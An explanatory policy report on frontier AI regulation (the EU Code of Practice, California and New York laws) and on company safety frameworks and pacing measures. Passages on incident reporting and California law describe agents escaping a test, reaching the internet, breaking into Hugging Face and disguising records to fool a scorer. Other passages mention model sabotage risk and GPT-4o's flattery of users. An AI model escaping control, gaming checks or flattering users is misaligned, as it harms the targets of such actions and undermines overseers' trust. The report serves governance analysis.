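The Safety and Security chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) explains in detail what a company should do under Article 55, which is itself about half a page long. Companies may show compliance in other ways, and following the Code isn't conclusive proof that they comply.

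The chapter joins two documents. The first is a company-wide safety framework, which describes how the company assesses systemic risks, when it tests, which levels of risk it accepts, and who is responsible (Commitment 8). The framework must define measurable risk tiers by what a model can do, with at least one tier above the current model, and describe the controls that each tier would require. It must also include the company's estimate of when it will reach the next tier.

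The second document is a Model Report, in which the company applies its framework to one model. It contains the test results, at least five randomly chosen samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test, and a detailed argument that the model's risks are acceptable. The samples let the AI Office check whether a score means what the company thinks it means. The report must also state the conditions under which the argument would stop being valid. For example, if the company assumed that no customer would let the model run unattended for a week, it should reassess the model when customers start doing so.

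| Stage | What the Code asks for |
|---|---|
| Design and training | Run quick tests at trigger points chosen in advance, such as an amount of training computation |
| Testing | Complete a full assessment before the model goes on the market |
| Internal use | Continue to use the model only if its systemic risks are acceptable |
| Release | Confirm the framework at least two weeks before, and give the AI Office the Model Report by release day |
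| Operation | Monitor use, report serious incidents, and normally update the reports on the most capable models every six months |
| Updating a live model | If a planned change undermines the argument for safety, reassess the model before releasing the change |
| Retirement | Protect the weights until the company securely deletes or publishes them, and keep documentation for ten years after release |

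A full assessment has four steps. The company identifies the systemic risks, analyses each one, and decides whether they are acceptable, allowing a margin for error. If they aren't, it adds controls and starts again from the first step. The quick tests at trigger points can be automatic and needn't meet the same standard, but a worrying result should lead to a deeper assessment.

The company may deliver a Model Report up to 15 business days late if it has already sent the AI Office a shorter version with its reasons for proceeding and the Office thinks it is acting in good faith. A model can therefore be on sale for three weeks before the Office sees the full report.

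The chapter covers only models, but companies following it should also consider the software, or scaffolds, that others might build around a model and the computing power available when it runs. A company that sells products based on its own model must monitor the model inside them. This partly addresses the concern of Goemans and colleagues that a product can do more than its model. But the company can't foresee every scaffold customers will write, and the makers of those scaffolds have no duties under the chapter.

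The company also chooses its own risk tiers and has to justify them. The AI Office can now challenge a poor justification, but two companies could still accept quite different levels of risk. Under the Code, a company has to judge each model's overall systemic risk, but the Code includes no method for adding up the risks of several models.

### When a model never leaves the company

The Model Report is due when a model goes on the market, so a company that keeps a powerful model for its own staff might never have to write one. Whether the Act applies to such a model at all is disputed.

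The EU AI Act excludes research, testing and development before a model or product reaches the market. Its definition of a general-purpose model also leaves out models that companies use for research or prototypes before they reach the market. *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act*, published by the IAPP, an association of privacy and AI governance professionals, concludes that the Act regulates only models on the EU market.

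Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, disagrees and argues that companies can't assume an in-house model is outside the Act. The way the Act treats a company's use of its own products supports this view. Under the amended text, set out in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a company can put a product "into service" by supplying it for its own use in the EU. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) cites recital 97 of the Act, under which a model counts as being on the market once its developer builds it into a product and puts that product into service. Purely internal processes are excepted if they aren't essential to a product or service for others and don't affect people's rights, but this exception doesn't cover models with systemic risk.

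If a frontier AI company gives a new model to its engineers in Dublin as a coding assistant, it has arguably put a product into service in the EU. If the model poses systemic risk, the exception doesn't apply and the company must meet the duties in Article 55, even though no customer has used the model.

This argument has two weak points. A recital guides the interpretation of a law but can't create a duty that the articles exclude. And if all the engineers work in San Francisco, the company may not be using the product in the EU.

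It also matters why the model is being used. An engineer who asks a model to write the company's billing software isn't testing the model, so the exclusion for research and testing fits poorly. It fits OpenAI's ExploitGym runs much better, because they were done solely to measure what the models could do. The exclusion doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions, but this probably refers to planned trials, not to agents that escape and reach the internet.

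Another argument is that an internal version of a model already on sale may count as part of the same model. The Commission's 2025 guidelines treat a model's lifecycle as starting with its main training run and continuing through later development.

This question is becoming more important because, as Andrš notes, AI companies increasingly use their models to develop new ones. The European Commission's *General FAQ* indicates that the rules can cover models used in internal processes that are essential to a product or service for others. A model that writes most of the code for a company's next commercial model could well fit that description, though EU courts haven't settled whether it does.

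### Why OpenAI had to report the Hugging Face incident

Incident reporting rules raise the same problem. OpenAI told the AI Office about the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) concludes that OpenAI had to report it, but that companies might not have to report future incidents.

The clearest ground for a duty to report is that GPT-5.6 Sol was used. It powered only about 5% of the agents involved, but customers could already use it, so OpenAI had duties for it under Article 55. If OpenAI had tested only the research model, it could have argued that the whole episode was testing before release and therefore outside the Act, even though Hugging Face would have suffered the same break-in.

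The type of harm also matters, because the Act defines a serious incident by its results: death or serious harm to health, serious harm to property or the environment, disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights. The Code adds serious cybersecurity breaches, and OpenAI has signed it. A company that hasn't signed could argue that a break-in of this kind caused no serious harm to property.

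Companies that follow the Code have two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harms. They must then send updates at least every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* notes that the Commission has published a template for these reports and doesn't treat a report as an admission of wrongdoing.

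These deadlines run from the day the company learns that its model was involved. OpenAI's monitors didn't raise the decisive alert until 19 July, six days after the break-in ended, so its five days may not have started until then. A company with worse monitoring would have had longer. This is hard to avoid, since companies can't report what they don't know, but it means that the deadlines lead to prompt reports only if companies detect incidents promptly.

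The rules mostly don't cover near misses, such as when an OpenAI agent reached the internet without permission in late May but apparently harmed nobody. The Code doesn't require a company to report a near miss by itself, though a near miss can oblige the company to update a Model Report, and the company should mention relevant near misses when it later reports a serious incident. Hearing about the May incident at the time would have been more useful to a regulator than anything OpenAI could report in late July, because there was still time to prevent the break-in.

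Article 73 sets up a separate reporting system for high-risk products, as draft guidance from the European Commission (2025) explains. Suppose a new version of the supplier's model makes Larkfield's assistant reject people from one ethnic group. Once the high-risk rules apply, Larkfield would have to report this to a national authority as the provider of the product. The supplier might also have to report it to the AI Office as the provider of the model. Each company would have part of the explanation, so the two authorities would need to compare the reports.

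### What California and New York require

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, has applied since January 2026. New York's RAISE Act applies from 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 on the understanding that legislators would amend it to follow California's law more closely.

Both laws start by defining a frontier model as one whose developer used more than 10²⁶ calculations to train it, including later fine-tuning. That threshold is ten times the one in the EU's presumption. Most duties apply only if the developer and its affiliates together also had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. A start-up could therefore train a frontier model and have only light duties until its revenue grew.

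| Duty | Level | Stage | California | New York |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework and follow it | Organisation | All, with a yearly review | Yes | Yes |
| Explain how the company protects unreleased weights | Organisation | Training onwards | In the framework | In the framework |
| Review the risks and controls for a model | Model | Before release or extensive internal use | As the framework describes | As the framework describes |
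| Send the state summaries of risks from internal use | Model | Internal use | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule | Similar duty |
| Publish a report on a new or substantially changed model | Model | Release | Yes | Yes |
| Report critical safety incidents | Model | Internal use and operation | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in danger | Within 72 hours, or sooner if lives are in danger |
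| Protect staff who report dangers | Organisation | All | Yes | No comparable section |
| File a disclosure statement with a new state office | Organisation | Before and during operation | No | Yes |

The table lists no product-level duties. If Larkfield worked in Los Angeles, neither law would require it to test its benefits assistant, and claimants would have to rely on consumer protection, discrimination and other laws.

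California law covers internal use more clearly than European law does. A large developer's framework must address the risks of the company's own use of a model, including the risk that the model evades the company's oversight. In Europe, much of this depends on a recital and on how lawyers interpret it.

The state laws require less in other ways. Each company writes its own framework. The state can punish a company for breaking its promises or misleading the public, but can't easily punish it for promising too little. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation in California, and $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones in New York. For a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars, bad publicity is probably a greater deterrent.

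Incident reporting is also narrower in California. The break-in was fairly clearly reportable under the EU Code but only arguably so in California, where the definition of a critical safety incident mostly requires injury, death or a catastrophe. The exception is a model that deceives its developer to defeat controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, and in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The incident might qualify because some of the OpenAI agents disguised their records and ExploitGym tested hacking rather than deception. But OpenAI could reply that the agents were trying to fool an automatic scorer and that nobody had shown a higher risk of catastrophe.

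A company can address both the EU Code and SB 53 in one framework, as METR's example framework does, marking which passages come from each. The EU and California definitions may diverge, however. According to the Center for Data Innovation, a technology policy think tank, the Commission can change the EU's thresholds itself as algorithms and hardware improve, whereas SB 53 only requires California to reassess its definition every year.

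Three US states have laws that require frontier safety frameworks, according to *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* by the advocacy group ARI. ARI also writes that the Trump administration regularly prevents the release of frontier models on unspecified criteria. If so, the government already decides whether American developers can release frontier models, but has not published standards for the evidence they need. Members of Congress have put forward three major proposals that would let the government block dangerous models, though none is law yet, as Transformer reported in *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026).

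### Should the law cover companies instead of models?

California's revenue test is a step towards the proposal in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) that laws on frontier AI should cover large developers, not particular models or uses. A law might apply to any company that spends more than a certain amount a year on AI research and development. The law's duties would cover all of the company's frontier work, much as banking supervision covers a whole bank, not just individual loans.

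Part of the dispute is about which trigger will last. *Regulating the AI Frontier*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains that training computation is an attractive trigger because, for a given type of model, it correlates strongly with ability and is fairly easy to define and check. But Caputo (2025) sees growing evidence that companies are moving away from improving models mainly through ever larger initial training runs. If so, rules designed around such runs will fit less and less well. For example, letting a finished model reason for longer can improve its performance without adding to its training computation.

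Spending would be a steadier measure, because a company at the frontier has to pay for researchers and computers whatever technique it uses. But it would also be cruder, because a company might spend heavily on AI for advertising without coming close to developing a dangerous capability.

Rules for companies also suit work that isn't about a single model. Even an excellent report on GPT-5.6 Sol would probably not have mentioned OpenAI's unmonitored tests, or the May warning that never reached the leaders handling the July response. A duty to monitor risky internal work, or to tell senior people about warnings, could apply to every model and test the company ran, including those it never intended to release. It would also avoid the argument over whether a model is legally on the market.

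Open weights are a problem for this approach. Most of the people and firms that modify a published model will be far too small for the law to cover, and some developers of open models may be abroad, where the law is hard to enforce. Supporters can reply that a law about models has the same problem, and that a law about companies can still bind the original developer before publication. This is a good reply for large developers within the law's reach, but it doesn't help with foreign developers or criminals.

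Another worry is that such laws favour the largest companies. A company with hundreds of lawyers can meet a new reporting duty more easily than a rival that has just crossed the threshold, and it has more influence over the rules. The usual answer is to set the threshold high. CSET points out that training the largest models costs tens or hundreds of millions of dollars, so a high computation threshold automatically exempts small developers. A high spending threshold would do the same. Costs would still jump at the threshold, so legislators could phase in the duties as a company grows.

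Influence over the rules is harder to deal with. The US government is considering a self-regulatory organisation for AI, in which the industry would write and enforce binding rules under a public supervisor. An article in Lawfare calls for careful design of such a body. It proposes that all frontier developers be required to follow the rules, with a right to appeal to the supervisor and then to a federal court. It acknowledges the criticism that the industry could capture the organisation, but argues that the organisation's governance and its relationship with the supervisor can provide checks. Those checks require a supervisor with enough expertise to recognise a weak rule, and most people with that expertise work for the companies.

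A company could also comply on paper by appointing a risk officer, holding meetings and publishing a framework, yet still release a dangerous model. A law can reduce this risk by requiring evidence about particular models as well as procedures. Under the EU Code, for example, companies are expected to provide random samples of test results and give independent evaluators access to the model versions with the fewest safeguards.

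If a small company discovered a much cheaper way to build a dangerous model, a spending threshold would miss it, and a computation threshold might too. Legislators could let a regulator designate such a company after testing its model, as the Commission can already designate a model as posing systemic risk. But the regulator would have to know that the model existed, which is least likely when a small company uses it only internally.

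Ball and Ramakrishnan's proposal is for frontier AI, so it doesn't replace rules for ordinary products. Larkfield will never spend enough on research to come under a law of this kind. If its assistant wrongly tells a claimant that she doesn't qualify for help with her rent, the supplier's board overseeing catastrophic risk well will make little difference to her. She needs Larkfield to have tested the assistant, and the city to have somebody who can check and correct the answer.

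## How do frontier AI companies apply their own safety frameworks?

California, New York and the EU's code of practice leave the largest developers to write their own safety frameworks. METR introduced the idea of such frameworks in 2023, and its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* counts twelve companies that have one. The policies of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind don't all assess the same thing, though they look similar.

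Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in version 3.4 since 8 July, relies mainly on scheduled reports. Every three to six months, the company publishes a Risk Report on all its publicly available models. The report also covers any internal model that could pose significantly greater risks of sabotage or automated research than models in earlier reports. Between reports, Anthropic publishes a separate analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model, or within 30 days of finding that an internal model poses significantly greater risks of these kinds.

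OpenAI applies its Preparedness Framework model by model. METR's comparison uses version 2, from April 2025, whose risk levels OpenAI was still using in September 2026. Version 2 covers every frontier model OpenAI plans to release, and agents that substantially extend what AI can do, including important agents that only OpenAI's staff use. It also covers significant changes in how an existing model is used, such as letting customers fine-tune it.

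Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), version 3.1, is also about models. The previous version, from September 2025, called for a risk assessment before the first release of a new frontier model, and another if a later version of the model had meaningful new abilities. It extended safety reviews to large-scale internal use of models that were very good at AI research. According to ConductAtlas, a service that tracks companies' terms, the current version requires an internal governance body to approve a safety case, a documented argument that the model is safe enough, before release.

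| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| What starts an assessment | The calendar, or a significantly more capable or riskier model | A new frontier model, a much more capable agent, or a significant change in use | A new frontier model, or a later version with meaningful new abilities |
| Training | No fixed test points during a run | Safeguards during development for models rated "Critical" | Checks throughout the model's life |
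| Internal use | The riskiest internal models | Important internal agents | Large-scale use of models with advanced research abilities |
| Release | Separate analysis if the model is significantly more capable | Assessment before release | Approved safety case before broad release |
| Later updates | Next Risk Report, or sooner after a large jump in ability | New assessment if the old one no longer applies | New assessment after meaningful new abilities |
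| Subject of the finding | All public models, some internal ones and the company's practices | One model or agent | One model |
| Who decides | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Chief executive or a delegate, advised by an internal safety group; the board can reverse the decision | An internal governance body |

In all three companies, insiders make the final decision. The analysis *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* supports much of the framework's latest revision but describes its new governance section as thin and its outside accountability as limited. Anthropic's policy gives more detail about who decides. It requires the chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer to promptly share each decision with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body. In most cases, though, the two executives make the decision before informing these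 bodies.

### How a capability threshold works

A capability threshold consists of a defined ability, a way of testing for it, and safeguards that apply once a model has it. Anthropic has two such thresholds for chemical and biological weapons.

The definitions specify whom the model helps, with what, and by how much. A model reaches the lower threshold if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as a science degree, to make or obtain a known type of weapon and use it with potentially catastrophic results. The higher threshold concerns new weapons that could do at least as much damage as COVID-19, and a model reaches it if a well-funded team could use the model in place of a world-leading specialist, of whom there may be only a few hundred.

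The definition also needs a baseline. For the higher threshold, Anthropic gives the example of a team with access only to the best AI models of 2023. If testers instead compared each new model with the previous year's, each improvement might look small, and no model would ever reach the threshold.

Testing is harder because nobody can ethically ask a team to build a real weapon, so testers must use harmless substitutes. Anthropic originally specified its tests in advance, but dropped this approach in October 2024 because fixed tests could miss new dangers or indicate danger too early, and its most accurate tests kept changing. It now weighs all the evidence and argues for a conclusion. This is probably better science, but it makes the result harder for outsiders to check, and Anthropic concedes that developers may have very different ideas of a good assessment.

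When a model reaches the lower threshold, Anthropic introduces classifiers that block dangerous requests, exemptions for trusted users, rewards for people who report ways around the classifiers, and stronger protection against theft of the model's weights. At the higher threshold, it plans to apply protections at least as strong to a wider range of uses, and to advise policymakers on how to detect the most worrying threats early.

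In its September 2026 system card, Anthropic treated Claude Opus 5.5 as having reached the lower threshold. In November it judged that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the higher one, so the additional safeguards didn't take effect. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz agreed with that judgement in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), but doubted that tests like these would reveal a sudden jump in ability before it happened.

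Anthropic recommends that the whole industry protect models above the higher threshold so well that even well-funded attackers would be unlikely to steal them or reliably get round their safeguards, but it doesn't promise to meet that standard alone. Even if tests identified these models perfectly, a model could therefore receive every safeguard Anthropic has committed to and still have less protection than Anthropic thinks would keep the risk reliably low.

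#### OpenAI's first "Critical" model

Version 2 of OpenAI's framework has two main levels, High and Critical. A High model needs adequate safeguards before release. A Critical model also needs them during development, and OpenAI is supposed to halt further development until it has specified those safeguards.

A model reaches the Critical level for hacking if, with the right tools and access, it can find unknown security flaws and work out how to exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out this level for Astra, a model still in development. After more tests, OpenAI concluded on 1 September that Astra had reached this level, the first OpenAI model to do so.

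Two days later OpenAI released the model as GPT-6 Astra. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), it was the most capable model the company had broadly deployed, and OpenAI had significantly strengthened the protections against harmful hacking.

OpenAI could give Astra its highest danger rating, Critical, and put it on sale the same week because the rating describes the model's ability before safeguards, whereas the decision to release it depends on the residual risk (the risk that remains after safeguards). OpenAI also had nearly four weeks between its first public warning and the release, because it acted on the possibility that Astra was Critical without waiting for proof. The weakness of this process is that OpenAI judged both the danger and the adequacy of its own protections.

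The same model might not have crossed any threshold at Anthropic, because none of the four in its policy covers hacking. Two cover weapons, one covers sabotage by AI systems and one covers automated research. These four are a minimum, so Anthropic can still discuss hacking in a Risk Report, and it manages some other dangers through separate policies. But because companies set different thresholds, a model without a "Critical" label is not necessarily safer than a rival's model that has one.

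### From one model at a time to the whole company

Anthropic's earlier policies tied assessments closely to individual models. The first version, from September 2023, called for tests every three months. Anthropic found that this encouraged frequent testing at the expense of thoroughness. In October 2024 it changed the trigger to either a fourfold increase in effective computing power (which also counts more efficient methods) or six months of improvements after the main training run.

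In May 2025, Anthropic still described its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless safeguards kept the risk below acceptable levels. Version 3.0 replaced this approach in February 2026. Anthropic now separates what it plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and it publishes Risk Reports and a roadmap of safety goals.

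Anthropic's main reason is that society faces the combined risk from all developers. If a careful company stops while others continue, the companies with the weakest protections may determine the pace of development, and the careful company may lose the ability to do useful safety research. Anthropic acknowledges this hasn't happened yet but thinks it is likely enough to prepare for.

Tests of individual models were also becoming less conclusive. In February 2026, Anthropic (2026) decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached its threshold for AI research, but found that ruling this out was increasingly difficult and required more subjective judgements than it would like. It therefore published a separate report on the risk of the model sabotaging Anthropic's work.

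Periodic reports can catch gradual improvements that a test of each big new model would miss. Suppose a company updates its model ten times, and each update improves it by 5% on some measure of ability. No single update looks significant, but together they make the model 63% better on that measure. A report due on a fixed date covers the whole change, even if nobody can identify which update made the model dangerous.

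The reporting schedule can also delay coverage of a new model. A Risk Report describes the company as it was up to 30 days before publication. If Anthropic releases a slightly improved model the day after that cut-off, and the next report comes six months after the last, nearly seven months will pass before a Risk Report covers the model. The system card published at release fills part of this gap, and the rule on significantly more capable models deals with the largest increases in capability.

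#### A threshold that measures the company

Anthropic's automated research threshold has moved partway towards the organisation level. A company crosses it if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress doubles in speed, plausibly because of automation, and seems likely to accelerate further.

Anthropic uses "double" to mean two years' progress in one. If progress normally multiplies a model's effective computing power by nine each year, a doubled rate would multiply it by 81. The evidence for a doubling is how quickly a company's successive models improve, so no test of a single model can reveal it.

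In November 2026, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to the Associated Press report *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (ABC News, 2026). METR's researchers attributed much of the increase to help from AI. This doesn't mean that Anthropic has crossed the threshold in its policy, because METR measured one kind of task against the previous year, whereas the threshold covers overall abilities and is set against the fastest sustained progress before AI contributed much. But the two measures are close enough that Anthropic should have to explain publicly why METR's estimate doesn't mean it has crossed the threshold.

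#### How far the reports cover the company

Anthropic's website describes the Risk Reports as quantifying risk across all its deployed models, but the policy itself is less ambitious. It requires an analysis of each type of threat and an overall assessment, but gives no method for adding risks together and no numerical limit for the total. Instead of meeting a limit, Anthropic has to explain whether it thinks the benefits justify the risks.

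The process includes some checks on that judgement. At least 200 employees receive the full report, and staff can report suspected breaches of the policy anonymously. About once a year, an outside organisation reviews whether Anthropic followed its procedures. Anthropic must get an outside review of a Risk Report's reasoning only if the report covers a model past the automated research threshold and the public version leaves out important information. The Trust can also request such a review at any time.

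Critics of version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy disagreed about whether greater honesty justified dropping firm promises. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz objected that Anthropic had broken commitments that people relied on when making important decisions, and that the new policy's basic principle was flexibility. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) thought it better for the company to be open about its constraints than to retain commitments it wouldn't follow in practice. GovAI valued the new reports but noted that they still rely largely on self-reporting, and worried that other companies would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own policies.

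Version 2 of OpenAI's framework already allowed the company to adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. Google DeepMind's framework, according to ConductAtlas, says that its security measures deliver their full benefit only if the industry broadly adopts them. All three companies link at least part of their own safety to what their competitors do.

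### Anthropic's measures of November 2026

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced several measures that apply to all of the company's work. Two months earlier, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) had argued that developers must improve their models more slowly. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposed laws to that end and described what Anthropic would do voluntarily.

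| Measure | Stage | What Anthropic holds back | What can continue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delay to the next pretraining run | Training | The start of the run, from November to January or later | Smaller-scale research |
| Paused general release | Release | New frontier models for the general public | Use of existing models |
| 14-day wait | Internal use | Capabilities research with each new frontier model | The same research with older models |

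Anthropic delayed pretraining, the first and usually the largest part of a model's training, to better secure the model's weights and improve its alignment, meaning how reliably the model behaves as its developers intend. Amodei stressed that no incident had prompted the delay, and will extend it if he isn't satisfied with progress by January. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) also reports the release pause, which is meant to last until Anthropic's filters against misuse improve.

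For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic won't use it for research that makes future models more capable. This wait addresses the danger that a model nobody properly understands yet may help to build a more powerful one. Amodei called the wait an experiment and proposed that the law require one of 60 to 90 days.

Anthropic took these measures before it had to. Amodei said the company delayed training because it had decided to demand a higher standard for the next generation, not because a model had crossed a threshold. In April, Anthropic clarified that its scaling policy allows it to pause whenever it sees fit. A firm that waited for a failed test would have less time to improve its security, and it might already have a dangerous model to protect.

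But a company can also drop a measure that it adopts at its own discretion. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded an organisation that works on AI standards, told Fortune (2026) after earlier slowdowns that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing" and not just ad hoc decisions. Pauses are difficult to verify. In the comments on StanislavKrym (2026), *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, one reader asked whether Anthropic had finished pretraining some models and would have spent the next weeks on later stages of training anyway. Another replied that an employee would probably expose a fake pause, but neither reader could check whether this one was real.

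The commercial cost is also hard to judge. Amodei called six weeks very substantial, because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. But Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement, less than two weeks after its stock market debut. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, noted that the company was also facing growing criticism from the AI safety community, which was once its closest ally. The extra time is useful only if Anthropic uses it to improve protection, whatever the motive.

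#### Why six weeks may postpone dangerous abilities by only days

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated that the six-week training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, although the group thinks this figure is slightly too low (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*). The effect is probably so small because Anthropic's other research continues. If engineers keep finding better methods while the large training run is on hold, the run can start later and still produce a better model than it would have in November.

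Lifland thought the 14-day wait would matter more if Anthropic kept it up throughout the period in which AI speeds up its own development. It would then delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all office work by about four weeks. A 60- to 90-day wait would delay the first milestone by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months.

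Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, looked instead at when superintelligence would arrive. They found that a 14-day wait would delay it by 37 days, since researchers could keep using the previous model, which would be only slightly worse. They used the AI Futures Project's own model, so their result doesn't independently confirm Lifland's.

Some critics think figures like these show that the measures are nearly worthless. Häggström had earlier compared AI development to driving at 90 km/h through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and took Amodei's first essay as an offer to slow to 50. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) says 85 is more accurate. Lifland called Amodei's essay a step in the right direction, but favours pausing AI research and seeking an international agreement.

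The estimate of two to three days covers only when dangerous capabilities arrive, not how well prepared the company will be, which was the stated purpose of the delay. If Anthropic uses the six weeks to close a security gap that could have let a foreign government steal the next model, it could prevent a disaster even if the model becomes dangerous on the same day. If the security work achieves little, the delay will have almost no benefit. The estimate also excludes any influence on rivals or legislators, and it depends on uncertain assumptions about how much AI will speed up research. The release pause, by contrast, keeps new models from people who might misuse them, so it could reduce harm without slowing progress at all.

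### What falls between the frameworks

A company can change what its customers can do without training a new model. On 29 September 2026, less than four weeks after releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI (2026) added an appendix to the model's system card about "dots", always-on agents that run on the same model. Because they run continuously, dots can attempt longer tasks and have more opportunities to go wrong.

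OpenAI's framework at least covers this kind of change, because it applies to more capable agents and significant new features. Anthropic's rules for extra analyses between Risk Reports refer to models, so a powerful new product built on an old model might not be analysed until the next regular report. At Google DeepMind, much depends on whether staff treat abilities that come from tools and software as new abilities of the model. A company could close this gap by treating a product launch as a new model under its framework if the product can do something dangerous that the original tests didn't cover.

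The frameworks do not cover less dramatic changes in a model's behaviour. An OpenAI update made GPT-4o flatter its users but gave it no new ability to build weapons or hack computers, so a capability threshold would not have stopped the update. Companies still need ordinary product testing to catch such harms.

Safety frameworks can also miss risks that arise when people combine models. A criminal might ask a well-guarded model only innocent questions about chemistry, then ask the rest of a downloaded model with no safeguards. Each developer could test its own model honestly and find it below the threshold, even though the two models together provide the help that both companies wanted to prevent. Anthropic's Risk Reports cover several of its own models, but no company's framework can control what other companies release.

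Comparisons between companies can make the combined risk easier to accept. Suppose five companies sell equally capable models, which together create a 5% yearly chance of a catastrophe through misuse. If one company withdrew its model, most attackers would switch to another, and the chance might fall only to 4.9%. Each company could then truthfully argue that its own model adds just 0.1 percentage points, but those five contributions add up to only 0.5 points, a tenth of the total risk.

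Anthropic calls this reasoning "marginal risk analysis" and has partly guarded against its misuse. If the reasoning plays a major role in a decision to proceed, the board and the Trust must both approve the Risk Report. The company must also say publicly when it considers the absolute risk significant, and describe what it has done to encourage regulation. This warns the public, but the 5% stays the same until somebody can make all five companies act together.

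Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, points out that some dangers don't depend on any particular model. For example, thieves could steal a company's discoveries about how to train AI and use them elsewhere, even if the company never built a dangerous model. Westover also doubts that anyone yet knows how to make a convincing case that a model capable of great harm is safe. If so, requiring such a case before release could simply legitimise companies' decisions to carry on.

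The AI Futures Project therefore prefers a cap on the computing power that companies may use for AI research. A cap would apply to a whole company and wouldn't depend on recognising a dangerous model in time. But it would slow safety research as well as work on making models more powerful, unless the rules exempted safety research and inspectors could tell the two apart.

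## What do organisations do in practice, and is there evidence that it works?

Frontier AI companies are a small minority of the organisations that have to manage AI risk. Larkfield, the small firm with the benefits assistant, is more typical. Its directors require every product the public uses to pass an independent adversarial test every three months. This rule shows that Larkfield says it tests its products, and dated test records would show that it does, but neither would show that fewer claimants lose money. That depends on whether the testers find the faults that matter and whether anybody fixes them.

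Researchers have collected plenty of evidence about what organisations say, less about what they do, and almost none about whether it reduces harm.

### What governance documents ask for at each stage

Laws and policies partly determine what organisations do. Researchers at the MIT AI Risk Repository, a project that catalogues AI risks, used a language model to assess AGORA, a large collection of AI governance documents. The model classified each document by which of six lifecycle stages it covered, from planning and design to operation and monitoring.

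The documents mention risks most often at deployment and during operation. The researchers think this favours late controls over early prevention, and they want more attention to data collection and processing. For example, if the pharmacy chain trained its tool for screening job applicants on years of decisions that favoured men, correcting the data once is easier than catching every unfair rejection afterwards.

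Five kinds of risk appear at all six stages: security weaknesses, unreliable performance, poor governance, loss of privacy and lack of transparency. Risks to society and risks specific to frontier AI get less attention or appear at only a few stages. The documents also contain little about some sectors, including hotels and restaurants, entertainment, property, farming and manufacturing.

The mapping ends at operation, so it doesn't show whether the documents cover retirement. It also has no separate stage for internal use, which is when OpenAI's agents escaped in July 2026. The language model probably misread some documents, and counting documents gives a short guideline as much weight as the EU AI Act.

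### What organisations report about themselves

The Hiroshima AI Process, which the G7 governments launched in 2023, includes a code of conduct for organisations that develop advanced AI. Organisations can voluntarily report how they follow it, and the OECD, an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy countries, publishes the reports. There were 25 reports in 2025, and the OECD's *How are AI developers managing risks?* analyses the first 20.

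The OECD's *G7 AI transparency reporting* summarises the practices those organisations reported at all three levels. Developers of highly capable models had set capability thresholds, filtered training data and fine-tuned their models to behave better. For products, organisations moderated outputs and released new versions gradually. At the organisation level, they described specialist committees, board oversight and incident response plans. Larger technology firms paid more attention to systemic risks and had more advanced ways of evaluating them. Companies that sell to consumers often published model or system cards, while those that sell to other businesses disclosed most information in contracts, which outsiders can't read.

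Bogen, Kerry and colleagues (2026), in *The HAIP Reporting Framework*, reviewed 24 of the 2025 reports and found clear differences between types of organisation.

| Type of organisation | What it described most fully | What was thin or missing |
|---|---|---|
| Developers of foundation models | Policies, often through links to their own frameworks and system cards | How the policies work in practice |
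| Large business technology companies | Safety teams, automated tests and compliance with several standards | Test results, as in most reports |
| Telecoms and IT services firms | Ethics committees and existing company-wide risk management | Problems specific to AI |
| Smaller developers | Risk assessment and testing | Governance structures |

The companies under the most public scrutiny sometimes gave the least detail, although they had the staff to give more. Smaller organisations, which had fewer documents to link to, tended to answer the questions directly.

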